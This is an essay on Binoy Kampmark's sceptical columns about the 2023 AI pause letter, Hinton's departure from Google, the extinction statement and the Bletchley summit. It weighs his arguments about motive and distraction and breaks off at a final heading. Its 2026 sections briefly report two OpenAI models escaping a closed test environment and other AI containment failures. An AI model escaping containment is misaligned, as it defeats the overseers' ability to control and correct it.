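# Binoy Kampmark's sceptical response to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction warnings

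## The warnings of spring 2023 and the columnist who doubted them

Binoy Kampmark is an Australian academic and political columnist who in 2023 wrote sceptically about public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Three prominent warnings came within ten weeks that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the "pause letter"). On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's chatbots, announced that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the "extinction statement"). Kampmark wrote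 about Hinton and the pause letter in May, and about the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November.

The gravest of these warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Many critics of the AI industry would rather discuss present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as unfair automated decisions about jobs and loans or biometric surveillance by governments. Kampmark is mostly interested in the people who give the warnings. In May he relied on what can be called the self-interest argument, that a warning deserves less trust if the people who give it gain from it or helped cause the danger. In November he presented the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from present harms. He took this argument largely from a letter by civil society groups.

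Kampmark's background is in law, history and international relations. He teaches legal and dispute studies at RMIT University in Melbourne, whose staff page, *Binoy Kampmark*, lists him as a lecturer in its heading and a senior lecturer in its text. He won a university medal at the University of Queensland in 2001 and later attended Selwyn College, Cambridge, as a Commonwealth Scholar. He researches war, diplomacy, refugees and terrorism, and contributes regularly to online outlets such as CounterPunch in the United States and Scoop in New Zealand. AI is not among his listed research interests. He writes about it as a political critic, and his training suits questions about who controls a technology and who writes its rules. Whether an AI system could escape human control is a different kind of question, and his 2023 columns contain no technical argument about it.

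### The pause letter

The letter came soon after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a form of generative AI, software that learns from very large collections of existing material and produces new text, images or other content on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on it. The institute dated its letter 22 March, and a week later Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,100 signatories.

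The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree to a pause. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for longer-lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

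This demand was narrower than a halt to AI. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that research in general could continue and existing products could stay on the market. It conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" needed a measure, and suggested the total computation used to train a model.

The signatories based their argument on four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them? And "should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signatories added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a sentiment Kampmark might have expressed himself. Only the last two questions plainly concern existential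 risk, while propaganda and lost work are nearer dangers. The institute's reference list is similarly mixed. Its first entry is a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and its second is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In its answers to questions, the institute named discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms AI systems already cause, and said it had supported regulation to address them.

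The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included the two men Kampmark singles out: Elon Musk, then head of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple.

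The Future of Life Institute's 5 May copy of the letter lists a sample of the most prominent signatories. They include Musk, Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. More than half of those listed are university academics, many of them in fields other than AI, so the technology executives who drew most of the headlines were a minority even among the prominent names.

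The letter had 27,565 signatures on that date and has since reached 31,810. These totals may include some false signatures, because someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters or ill-wishers added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The institute said that it had then improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

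### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton had spent his career on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data. In 2012 he and two of his students at the University of Toronto built one that taught itself to identify common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million the following year, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and another collaborator. He was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* describes the job as part-time. Kampmark also calls him head of the Google Brain team, but the news reports of his resignation do not describe him that way.

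The *New York Times* broke the story on Monday 1 May, after a long interview at Hinton's home in Toronto. *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that Hinton had given notice in April and wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said part of him now regretted his life's work, and offered what he called "the normal excuse", that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He expected fake images and text to spread until ordinary people could no longer tell what was true. He also thought AI might take away more than drudge work, and he did not see how to keep bad actors from misusing it.

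He had also changed his mind about timing. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him telling the *Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He had said some of this in public while still at Google. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, cites a CBS interview from March in which he said that general-purpose AI was perhaps 20 years away or less and that people would have to think hard about how to control machines that could improve themselves.

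Hinton objected to one aspect of the *Times* story the same day. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly." The two accounts differ only slightly, since Metz also gave the wish to speak freely about AI as the reason for the resignation. But Metz reported too that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, which is probably why Hinton thought the story implied otherwise. Hinton was 75, and Brown notes that he gave his age as part of the reason for leaving.

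### The extinction statement

Four weeks later Hinton signed a much shorter text from the Center for AI Safety. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show them how many others shared that concern.

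The signatories included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mostaque and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the release that industry and governments had to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks, including malicious use and misinformation.

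Unlike the pause letter, the statement contains no demand on anyone in particular, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training larger models. This may help to explain why the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed the statement while none of them appears among the pause letter's prominent signatories. The two lists still overlap considerably, as this selection shows.

| Name | Position in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
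|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto; at Google until May | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Signed | Signed |
| Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | Signed | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX, Twitter | Signed | Not among the featured names |
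| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | Signed | Not among the featured names |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Not among the prominent names | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Not among the prominent names | Signed |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Not among the prominent names | Signed |

Metz and Prakash both report that Hinton did not sign the pause letter. His name is also missing from the institute's sample of prominent signatories, which would very likely have included him. It comes first on the Center for AI Safety's list. In early coverage, DW attributed to Hinton the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which comes from the pause letter. Kampmark approvingly quotes Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, against Hinton. Yet Yampolskiy signed the pause letter that Kampmark distrusts, and his name is also on the center's list as it stood on 31 May.

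### What Kampmark published, and when

Small political websites often share each other's material, so a search for Kampmark's writing on AI turns up more articles than he wrote. His May article, the "Hinton column" from here on, appeared in CounterPunch on 17 May under its best-known title, *Geoffrey Hinton, AI, and Google's Ethics Problem* (Kampmark, 2023). ScheerPost ran the same text that day, crediting another site, Countercurrents. Independent Australia published it as *AI: Nothing artificial about Google's ethical conflicts*, with small changes to the wording. For example, the Google researcher Timnit Gebru "was scalped" in ScheerPost's version but "was fired" in Independent Australia's.

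The column is a little older than these printings. On 14 May a blog published GPT News Room's *The Dilemma of AI Ethics in Relation to Google's Collaboration* (2023), which follows Kampmark's article almost point by point in what reads like a machine's paraphrase. It is an unreliable guide to what he wrote, since it presents Hinton as a possible "hypocrite", for instance, a word Kampmark does not use. But it shows that he had published the column by 14 May, at least sixteen days before the extinction statement came out, so nothing in the column can be a reply to that statement.

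New Zealand's Scoop published Kampmark's "Bletchley column" in early November 2023 as *Rishi Sunak's AI Pitch: The Bletchley Declaration*, and Independent Australia reprinted it under another title. *Foolish exclusions* (Kampmark, 2023), which Dissident Voice published on 11 November, counts as a separate work and brings the total to three columns, although it repeats several passages on the treatment of the Chinese delegates. Its subject is the folly of excluding China. It opens with the attempts to regulate atomic power after 1945, discusses American restrictions on chip exports and leaves out the civil society letter that takes up much of the Bletchley column.

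Kampmark does not mention the one-sentence extinction statement, which Hinton signed on 30 May, in either of his November columns. The closest he comes is a short passage, used in both, about a different statement on existential risk that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed. He expressed distrust of Hinton and of the pause letter's signatories, but gave no opinion on the extinction statement itself.

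## May 2023: Kampmark on Hinton, the pause letter and Google

Kampmark opens the Hinton column by saying that readers should look at the motives of people who criticise AI and ask what they stand to gain. He thinks Hinton deserves sharper scrutiny than most. He recounts that Hinton belonged to the "connectionists", who build networks loosely modelled on the brain, at a time when the field preferred the "symbolists", who wrote out rules for machines to follow. Faster computers and larger datasets then made the connectionist approach work, and technology companies hired its leading figures at what Kampmark calls "absurd salaries". He writes that it was "a bit rich" for Hinton to turn critic after this.

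He deals with the pause letter more briefly. After quoting its four questions, he writes that the signatures "somewhat diminished the value of the warnings", since many signatories had done much to bring about the automation and loss of control they feared. His examples are Musk and Wozniak, whose signatures, he says, should stir "bullshit detectors the world over". He does not explain what either man would gain from a pause. He also does not ask whether the laboratories would observe one, though a political writer might be expected to.

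Kampmark treats Hinton the same way, at greater length. He says that Hinton is "obviously seeking other pastures" and promoting himself by mildly condemning his own creation. As evidence, he quotes Hinton's remark that he once thought machines smarter than people were a long way off and no longer does. Hinton is admitting an error in that remark, and it is hard to find much vanity in it.

Kampmark's next objection is better. In his tweet about leaving Google, Hinton treated the dangers of AI as separate from the company, whose conduct he praised. Kampmark reasons that if people can discuss those dangers apart from the companies that profit from AI, developers such as Hinton escape any charge of complicity. The point holds whatever Hinton's motives were, though Kampmark overstates how far Hinton had excused Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton called Google a "proper steward" of the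 technology. In Metz's original article, that praise covered Google's conduct only until the previous year, and Hinton then described a competition between the technology giants that might be impossible to stop.

The rest of the column is about dissent inside companies. Kampmark writes that Hinton seemed unable to criticise AI or suggest regulation from within Google, which "undercuts the sincerity of the move". He quotes Yampolskiy's view that researchers should be able to worry about safety without quitting. He accuses Google of muzzling its staff, citing the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team. He ends with Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work, and predicts that Hinton will sleep well.

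Kampmark never argues that the dangers are unreal, though he comes close with the phrase "actual or imagined" in his first sentence. He calls AI a "monster" that Hinton helped to create and complains that Hinton's condemnation is too mild, which would make little sense if he thought AI harmless. The column gives readers reasons to distrust certain people but doesn't help them judge whether AI could escape human control.

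### The column's facts

Several details are wrong or incomplete. One is the claim that Hinton led the Google Brain team, which the news reports do not support. This matters a little, because the less power he had at Google, the less his failure to change it from within counts against him.

Kampmark also describes Jeff Dean, who issued Google's statement on Hinton's departure, as head of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis held that job, and Dean was Google's chief scientist, as Daily Times correctly states. Kampmark does not mention that Dean had also announced Gebru's exit to Google's staff in 2020, which would have helped his argument.

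The term "self-training" describes the 2012 network only loosely. The network adjusted its own internal connections, but it learned from photographs that people had already labelled. Its link to generative AI is indirect, because it sorted images rather than generating them. But Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who built it with Hinton, became one of the most influential scientists at OpenAI.

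The two dismissals are the most disputed part of Kampmark's account. He writes that Google fired Gebru in December 2020 after she co-authored work on the dangers of AI trained on huge amounts of data. Fortune (2020) reports that Google had asked her to withdraw a paper on large language models. These models help to run search engines and digital assistants, so the paper concerned Google's main business. Kampmark defends Gebru but distrusts the pause letter, which lists her paper as its first reference.

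Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the main emails from both sides. Dean told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone the reviewers had consulted, and that Google accepted her resignation. In her own email, Gebru describes a meeting called at a few hours' notice, where a senior manager ordered her to retract the paper by the following week and she was not allowed to know who had written the criticisms. According to The Next Web, Gebru agrees that she set conditions and offered to work out a last date, but she denies resigning and says that Google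 sacked her over an email to colleagues.

Mitchell lost her job in February 2021 after what Kampmark calls "an internal inquiry" into Gebru's dismissal. According to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Mitchell had searched company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment, whereas Kampmark's phrase suggests an official inquiry. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data.

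Kampmark leaves out Google's reasons for both departures, which would have complicated his account but not refuted it. According to Dean, managers blocked a critical paper partly because it cited too little of the research showing improvement. NDTV reports that he later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

The two cases are hard to reconcile with Kampmark's complaint about Hinton. If Google pushes out researchers who criticise its technology, Hinton had good reason to leave before speaking, and his earlier reserve is weak evidence that he was insincere. In May 2023 the IET, a British engineering institution, suggested another reason to leave, which was that people would always have wondered whom a senior Google employee was speaking for. Hinton had also spoken publicly before he left Google, when he discussed the control of self-improving machines on CBS in March.

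Kampmark could reply that Hinton, famous and near retirement, risked far less by speaking than Gebru had. Daily Dot reported at the time that many people in technology were pointing to women who had raised concerns while still in their jobs and lost them soon afterwards. Korn reports that Hinton told CNN he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", but Fast Company describes him as playing down Gebru's concerns on the same network because they were less "existentially serious" than his own. That remark would have supported Kampmark's argument better than the tweet he chose.

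### How much a motive should count

A motive is a reason to give a warning less weight, but it cannot show that the warning is false, because people with something to gain are sometimes right. Probability theory measures that weight with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a person would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real. A listener multiplies their earlier odds of the danger by this ratio to get the odds they should give it after hearing the warning.

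The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They are based on a listener who at first thinks the danger is 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9).

| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a strong motive to warn | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Has little motive to warn | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |

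The speaker's motive makes a large difference, and to that extent Kampmark's rule is sound. But even a warning from the speaker with the strong motive leaves the listener slightly more worried. A warning should lower the listener's estimate of the danger only if the speaker was more likely to give it when there was no danger, and Kampmark gives no reason to think that this is true of any of the signatories.

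The chance of a false warning must also account for honest mistakes. A researcher who sincerely believes in the danger will warn about it whether or not the belief is correct, so sincerity alone does not lower the figure from 0.6 to 0.1. The researcher must also be good at judging the question. A thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent warnings, because the signatories read the same research and answered the same invitation.

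Kampmark mixes this complaint with another, that Hinton and the signatories helped to cause the danger. Their complicity may make them blameworthy, but it has little bearing on whether they are right. Someone who built a technology probably understands it better than most people, and damages their own record by calling it dangerous. Kampmark partly concedes this when he says that Hinton "should know better than most".

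### Who stood to gain

The strongest later evidence for Kampmark's suspicions about his targets concerns Musk. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, and announced it in July. A six-month halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while he hired staff and bought chips. Kampmark did not mention xAI in May, when his suspicion was still a hunch. Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded the company, which counts against that suspicion.

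Wozniak had no AI laboratory to protect. The argument also fits poorly with the academics who made up more than half of the prominent signatories, because a pause does not give them a commercial lead, although public alarm can bring them attention and research money. Bengio, one of those academics, called the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy" in a *Financial Times* interview, which Fortune (2023) reported the day after CounterPunch ran Kampmark's column.

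Hinton left a senior post, but he was 75 and had sold his company years earlier, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. He did gain publicity. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggests that he may be more famous for his warnings than for the research that won him the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. But he has kept up the campaign for more than three years, so he was probably not just trying to make his exit from Google look good.

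Hinton has also become more specific about regulation. In October 2026 he and Bengio joined some 400 other scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. They also want companies to make AI security breaches public. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, adds that they want models that can hack to be cut off from the internet by default. Kampmark had faulted Hinton for suggesting no regulatory framework while at Google. These proposals came too late to answer that complaint, but they make Hinton's sincerity harder to doubt.

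Gebru and Mitchell had made a sharper version of the self-interest argument in 2022. According to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that companies have "profit motives" for persuading the public that their systems can reason and understand. They say who gains and how, which Kampmark mostly does not. Their argument could easily be extended to claim that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products seem powerful and therefore worth investing in.

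The journalist Garrison Lovely tested that broader claim in December 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should be spreading it, but he found most of them doing the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general, human-like abilities, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company Lovely found who had explicitly described AI as an existential risk.

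Google, Meta and OpenAI also lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. If the companies had wanted to invite regulation by making the public fear their products, they would have had less reason to oppose the bill.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign of alarm, which Kampmark had not alleged in May. It is weaker evidence against such a campaign by the specialised laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders do talk about extinction. Lovely himself noticed that Sam Altman's warnings softened as OpenAI came closer to profit. Altman may once have found alarm useful for attracting money and staff, or commercial pressure may have made an honest worry inconvenient.

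By September 2026 Altman was warning about AI again. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics responded by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour them over smaller rivals. The Axios reporters disagreed, after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies who had sounded increasingly frightened.

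### Dissent from inside in 2026

Kampmark's view that a sincere critic should be able to speak from inside a company gained support in July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, among them Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that they signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. The letter shows that employees can warn the public without resigning first, although the signatories had the protection of numbers, which Hinton lacked in 2023.

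Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting questions like Kampmark's. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. The same article notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably with their shares secure, a comparison unfavourable to Hinton.

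Coxon's case weakens the self-interest argument, because he gave up money to deliver his warning, but it does so less clearly than some coverage implied. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that giving up the shares shielded him from the charge of profiting, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes his warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning is correct. Forlini also faulted him for offering no documents or specific examples, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

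Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), answered Coxon publicly while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align systems far more capable than people. Kampmark could fairly ask why Hinton had not been as blunt at Google. But Anthropic has a reputation for caution, so a warning from its staff embarrasses it less than a similar one would have embarrassed Google in 2023, and may even help it.

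A closer parallel to Google's treatment of Mitchell came in early October, when OpenAI fired three researchers who, it told CBS News, had "mishandled sensitive information". Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they worked on safety and had allegedly passed the information to an outside AI safety group. Google had given much the same reason for dismissing Mitchell. In both cases, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company was punishing dissent or enforcing an ordinary rule.

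Two days later David Robinson explained in the *Atlantic* why he had quit OpenAI, where he had helped draft the framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen safety reports for 12 major model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson supports Kampmark's best point, because he blamed a named company's culture and did not treat the danger as separate from it. His career also counts against the idea that sincere people work from within, since he tried that for three and a half years and did not get the level of care he thought necessary.

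On 8 October Bengio went further and asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading laboratories. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, grants that they have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has something to gain, since he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. Kampmark's question is a reasonable one to put to him.

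Bengio's account of his own past is harder to reconcile with Kampmark's scepticism. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he calls this "motivated reasoning". If self-interest keeps many researchers quiet, as it did Bengio, it holds back more warnings than it produces, and a late warning from someone in Hinton's position deserves more weight than Kampmark gave it. Bengio's view of the chief executives, though, is close to Kampmark's. He writes that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have often spoken of the risk and "have not done enough to address it".

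## From the extinction statement to the Bletchley summit: present harms and who writes the rules

Kampmark does not seem to have returned to AI after the extinction statement, though Hinton's name at the top of it gave him an obvious reason to. Scoop lists eleven columns by him between 31 May and 20 June 2023, on subjects including the AUKUS submarine pact, a merger in professional golf and Melbourne's transport tickets. None of their titles or opening lines refers to the statement. The closest in subject is a 14 June column about Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist who wanted to bring down industrial society. No title mentions AI in *Binoy's recent articles*, a collection of his work in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations. He usually gives the same columns to several outlets, so he probably did not write a full column on the statement, though he may have mentioned it in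 passing.

Any account of his view of the statement is therefore inference. His May argument would easily extend to it, because the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a warning about their own product. The statement also proposes no regulation, an omission he had faulted in Hinton. But he had not called the danger absurd, and he opened his November column on China with the post-1945 attempts to control atomic power. He might have accepted the comparison with nuclear war and objected only to the people making it.

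RMIT University's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* collects comments from four of Kampmark's colleagues, but not from him. Matt Duckham, a professor of geospatial sciences, called the extinction statement "an astonishing overreaction" to what were "just statistical models of word frequencies". Matthew Warren, who directs the university's cyber security centre, wrote that generative AI would not end humanity. Kampmark never made either claim. Duckham also expected the signatories to look back "sheepishly" within months or years, but more than three years later Hinton and Bengio are asking for an international regulator.

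Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, came closer to Kampmark's view. She said that such warnings distract from misinformation, bias and other present harms, and that people should ask who controls AI tools and who gains from them. Fan Yang, a research associate, did not dismiss the danger but thought it depended on how people design and use AI. She expected the risks to fall mostly on those who are already disadvantaged.

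### The Bletchley column

The British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking centre. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government. Just over a hundred people took part, and 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on managing the risks of AI. Michael Frank explains in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, that officials deliberately limited the summit to the most advanced general-purpose models. Delegates discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control and the effects of AI's spread through society.

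Kampmark starts with the summit's guests, naming Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Musk's xAI among the companies. He takes from TechCrunch the idea that Britain wanted to "stake out a territory for itself" in AI. He also notes that Russia and the Nordic states were missing, and that Brazil and "a few others" represented the Global South. That description slightly understates the Global South's presence. According to CSIS, the guests included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, none of which belonged to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, the existing forums where governments discussed AI.

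He is sharper about China, which he says Britain invited "with the reluctance one affords an influential but undesirable guest". He cites deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden's remark that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions in which "like-minded countries" worked together. The restriction was real, but Martin thinks the invitation mattered more. Sunak presumably had to secure American consent for it, and global rules would be worth little without China's signature. Frank also noticed a drawback to the invitation. The discussion of cyberattacks seems to have covered only non-state actors, although China greatly concerns cybersecurity officials in Washington. If delegates avoided the subject to avoid conflict, that is a reason to hold some sessions without China.

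Sunak, the British prime minister, told the summit that legislation was premature, because governments first "need to know exactly what you're legislating for". Kampmark does not answer this. He writes only that "Musk must have been overjoyed", an odd guess about a man who had signed the pause letter, which called for a government moratorium. Martin thought Musk even seemed to share the fear of extinction in his public conversation with Sunak after the summit. The guess makes more sense if Musk's interests had changed once he had an AI company to run, but Kampmark does not say so. He distrusted Musk in May for asking for restraint and in November for supposedly welcoming its absence, so readers learn little about either position from his suspicion.

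Kampmark finds the Declaration bland and its opening, on the "enormous global opportunities" of AI, too rosy. He says that it includes concerns about misuse and loss of control "for the sake of form". Soon afterwards he quotes campaigners who complain that the summit was "overly focused" on existential risk. These views are hard to reconcile unless the delegates' discussions differed from what they published. The campaigners also wrote before the summit began, so they were judging its agenda and guest list rather than the Declaration.

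### The letter to Sunak

More than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners signed the letter, published on 30 October. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the organisers as the Trades Union Congress, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI. Signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla.

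Nearly everything in the Bletchley column about present harms comes from this letter. The signatories described people being fired by algorithm and lenders unfairly profiling applicants by identity or postcode. They objected to biometric surveillance and to "discredited predictive policing", in which police use software to forecast crime. They also said a few technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. Kampmark repeats the list with evident approval and adds no examples of his own. In Scoop he introduces it with a quotation from the letter. Independent Australia's *Sunak's AI summit* omits that quotation, so its readers could easily mistake the examples for his own research.

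His version differs slightly from the original. The signatories accuse corporations of seeking to "shape" the rules, which he renders as "change". He also writes that "authoritarian regimes" were using biometric surveillance, but the signatories had called the surveillance itself "authoritarian", in a passage about people "in the UK and across the world". His wording excludes democratic governments from the criticism. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said at the time that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

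Kampmark also leaves out the end of the passage. After listing the present harms, the signatories wrote that dealing with them successfully "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". They thought the summit had its priorities wrong, but they did not tell governments to ignore future risks. Their position is more careful than Kampmark's comment that "futuristic" talk misrepresented the current threat.

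The letter's complaint about the guest list was better founded than its complaint about the agenda. Frank reports that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met separately at the British Library, because the government had not invited them to Bletchley. But the delegates did discuss bias, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth under their fourth topic. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, also argued for attention to present harms. Kampmark mentions her only as Joe Biden's "emissary". In a speech at the American embassy on the first day, she described an elderly man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

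### Chinese academics and the drafting of rules

Near the end of the column Kampmark turns to several Chinese academics at the summit, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao. They had signed a statement showing more concern about existential risk than either the Declaration or Biden's recent executive order on AI. Citing the *Financial Times*, he lists their proposals:

- an international regulatory body
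- compulsory registration and auditing of advanced AI systems
- procedures for shutting a system down instantly
- a requirement that developers spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety

Kampmark reports all this without mocking the academics or asking what they might gain, a courtesy he did not extend to Hinton or the pause letter's signatories. This may be because the Chinese group asked for specific controls on developers, or simply because its treatment at the summit suited his argument about China. Either way, the passage counts against the distraction argument, because these academics took existential risk more seriously than the assembled governments did, and that led them to ask for stricter regulation. Their rules would not help someone refused a loan by a bank's software unless the regulator counted that software as advanced AI, but they would give a public authority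 some power over the companies that the letter's signatories worried about.

Kampmark seems to favour strong rules. He mocks the Declaration's vagueness and the decision to postpone legislation, and he grants that countries have occasionally united against a threat. But he thinks international bodies such as the United Nations are brittle and open to manipulation, and he proposes no alternative. He ends by asking, "Rules will no doubt be drafted, but by whom?" The context suggests that he expects powerful governments and large technology companies to draft them. He does not report the answer given by the letter's signatories, who wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

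Martin, who views the summit much more favourably, shares part of this worry. He calls it regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford to comply with expensive rules and new competitors often cannot, so a company that asks for regulation may be protecting its position. Martin also thinks governments cannot make progress without the companies that are investing billions in the technology. Kampmark does not address this difficulty, but a regulator that excluded developers would struggle to learn what their systems can do.

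He has since written about AI more often. Scoop lists four columns on it in October 2026, about chatbot lawsuits, the Pentagon, Gaza, and the appearance of OpenAI and Anthropic at the United Nations. In the UN column, he describes officials there as "in a muddle" over how to approach the technology. Judging by the columns' titles and extracts, he is still more interested in what companies and governments do with AI than in whether it could escape human control.

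### Does talk of extinction distract?

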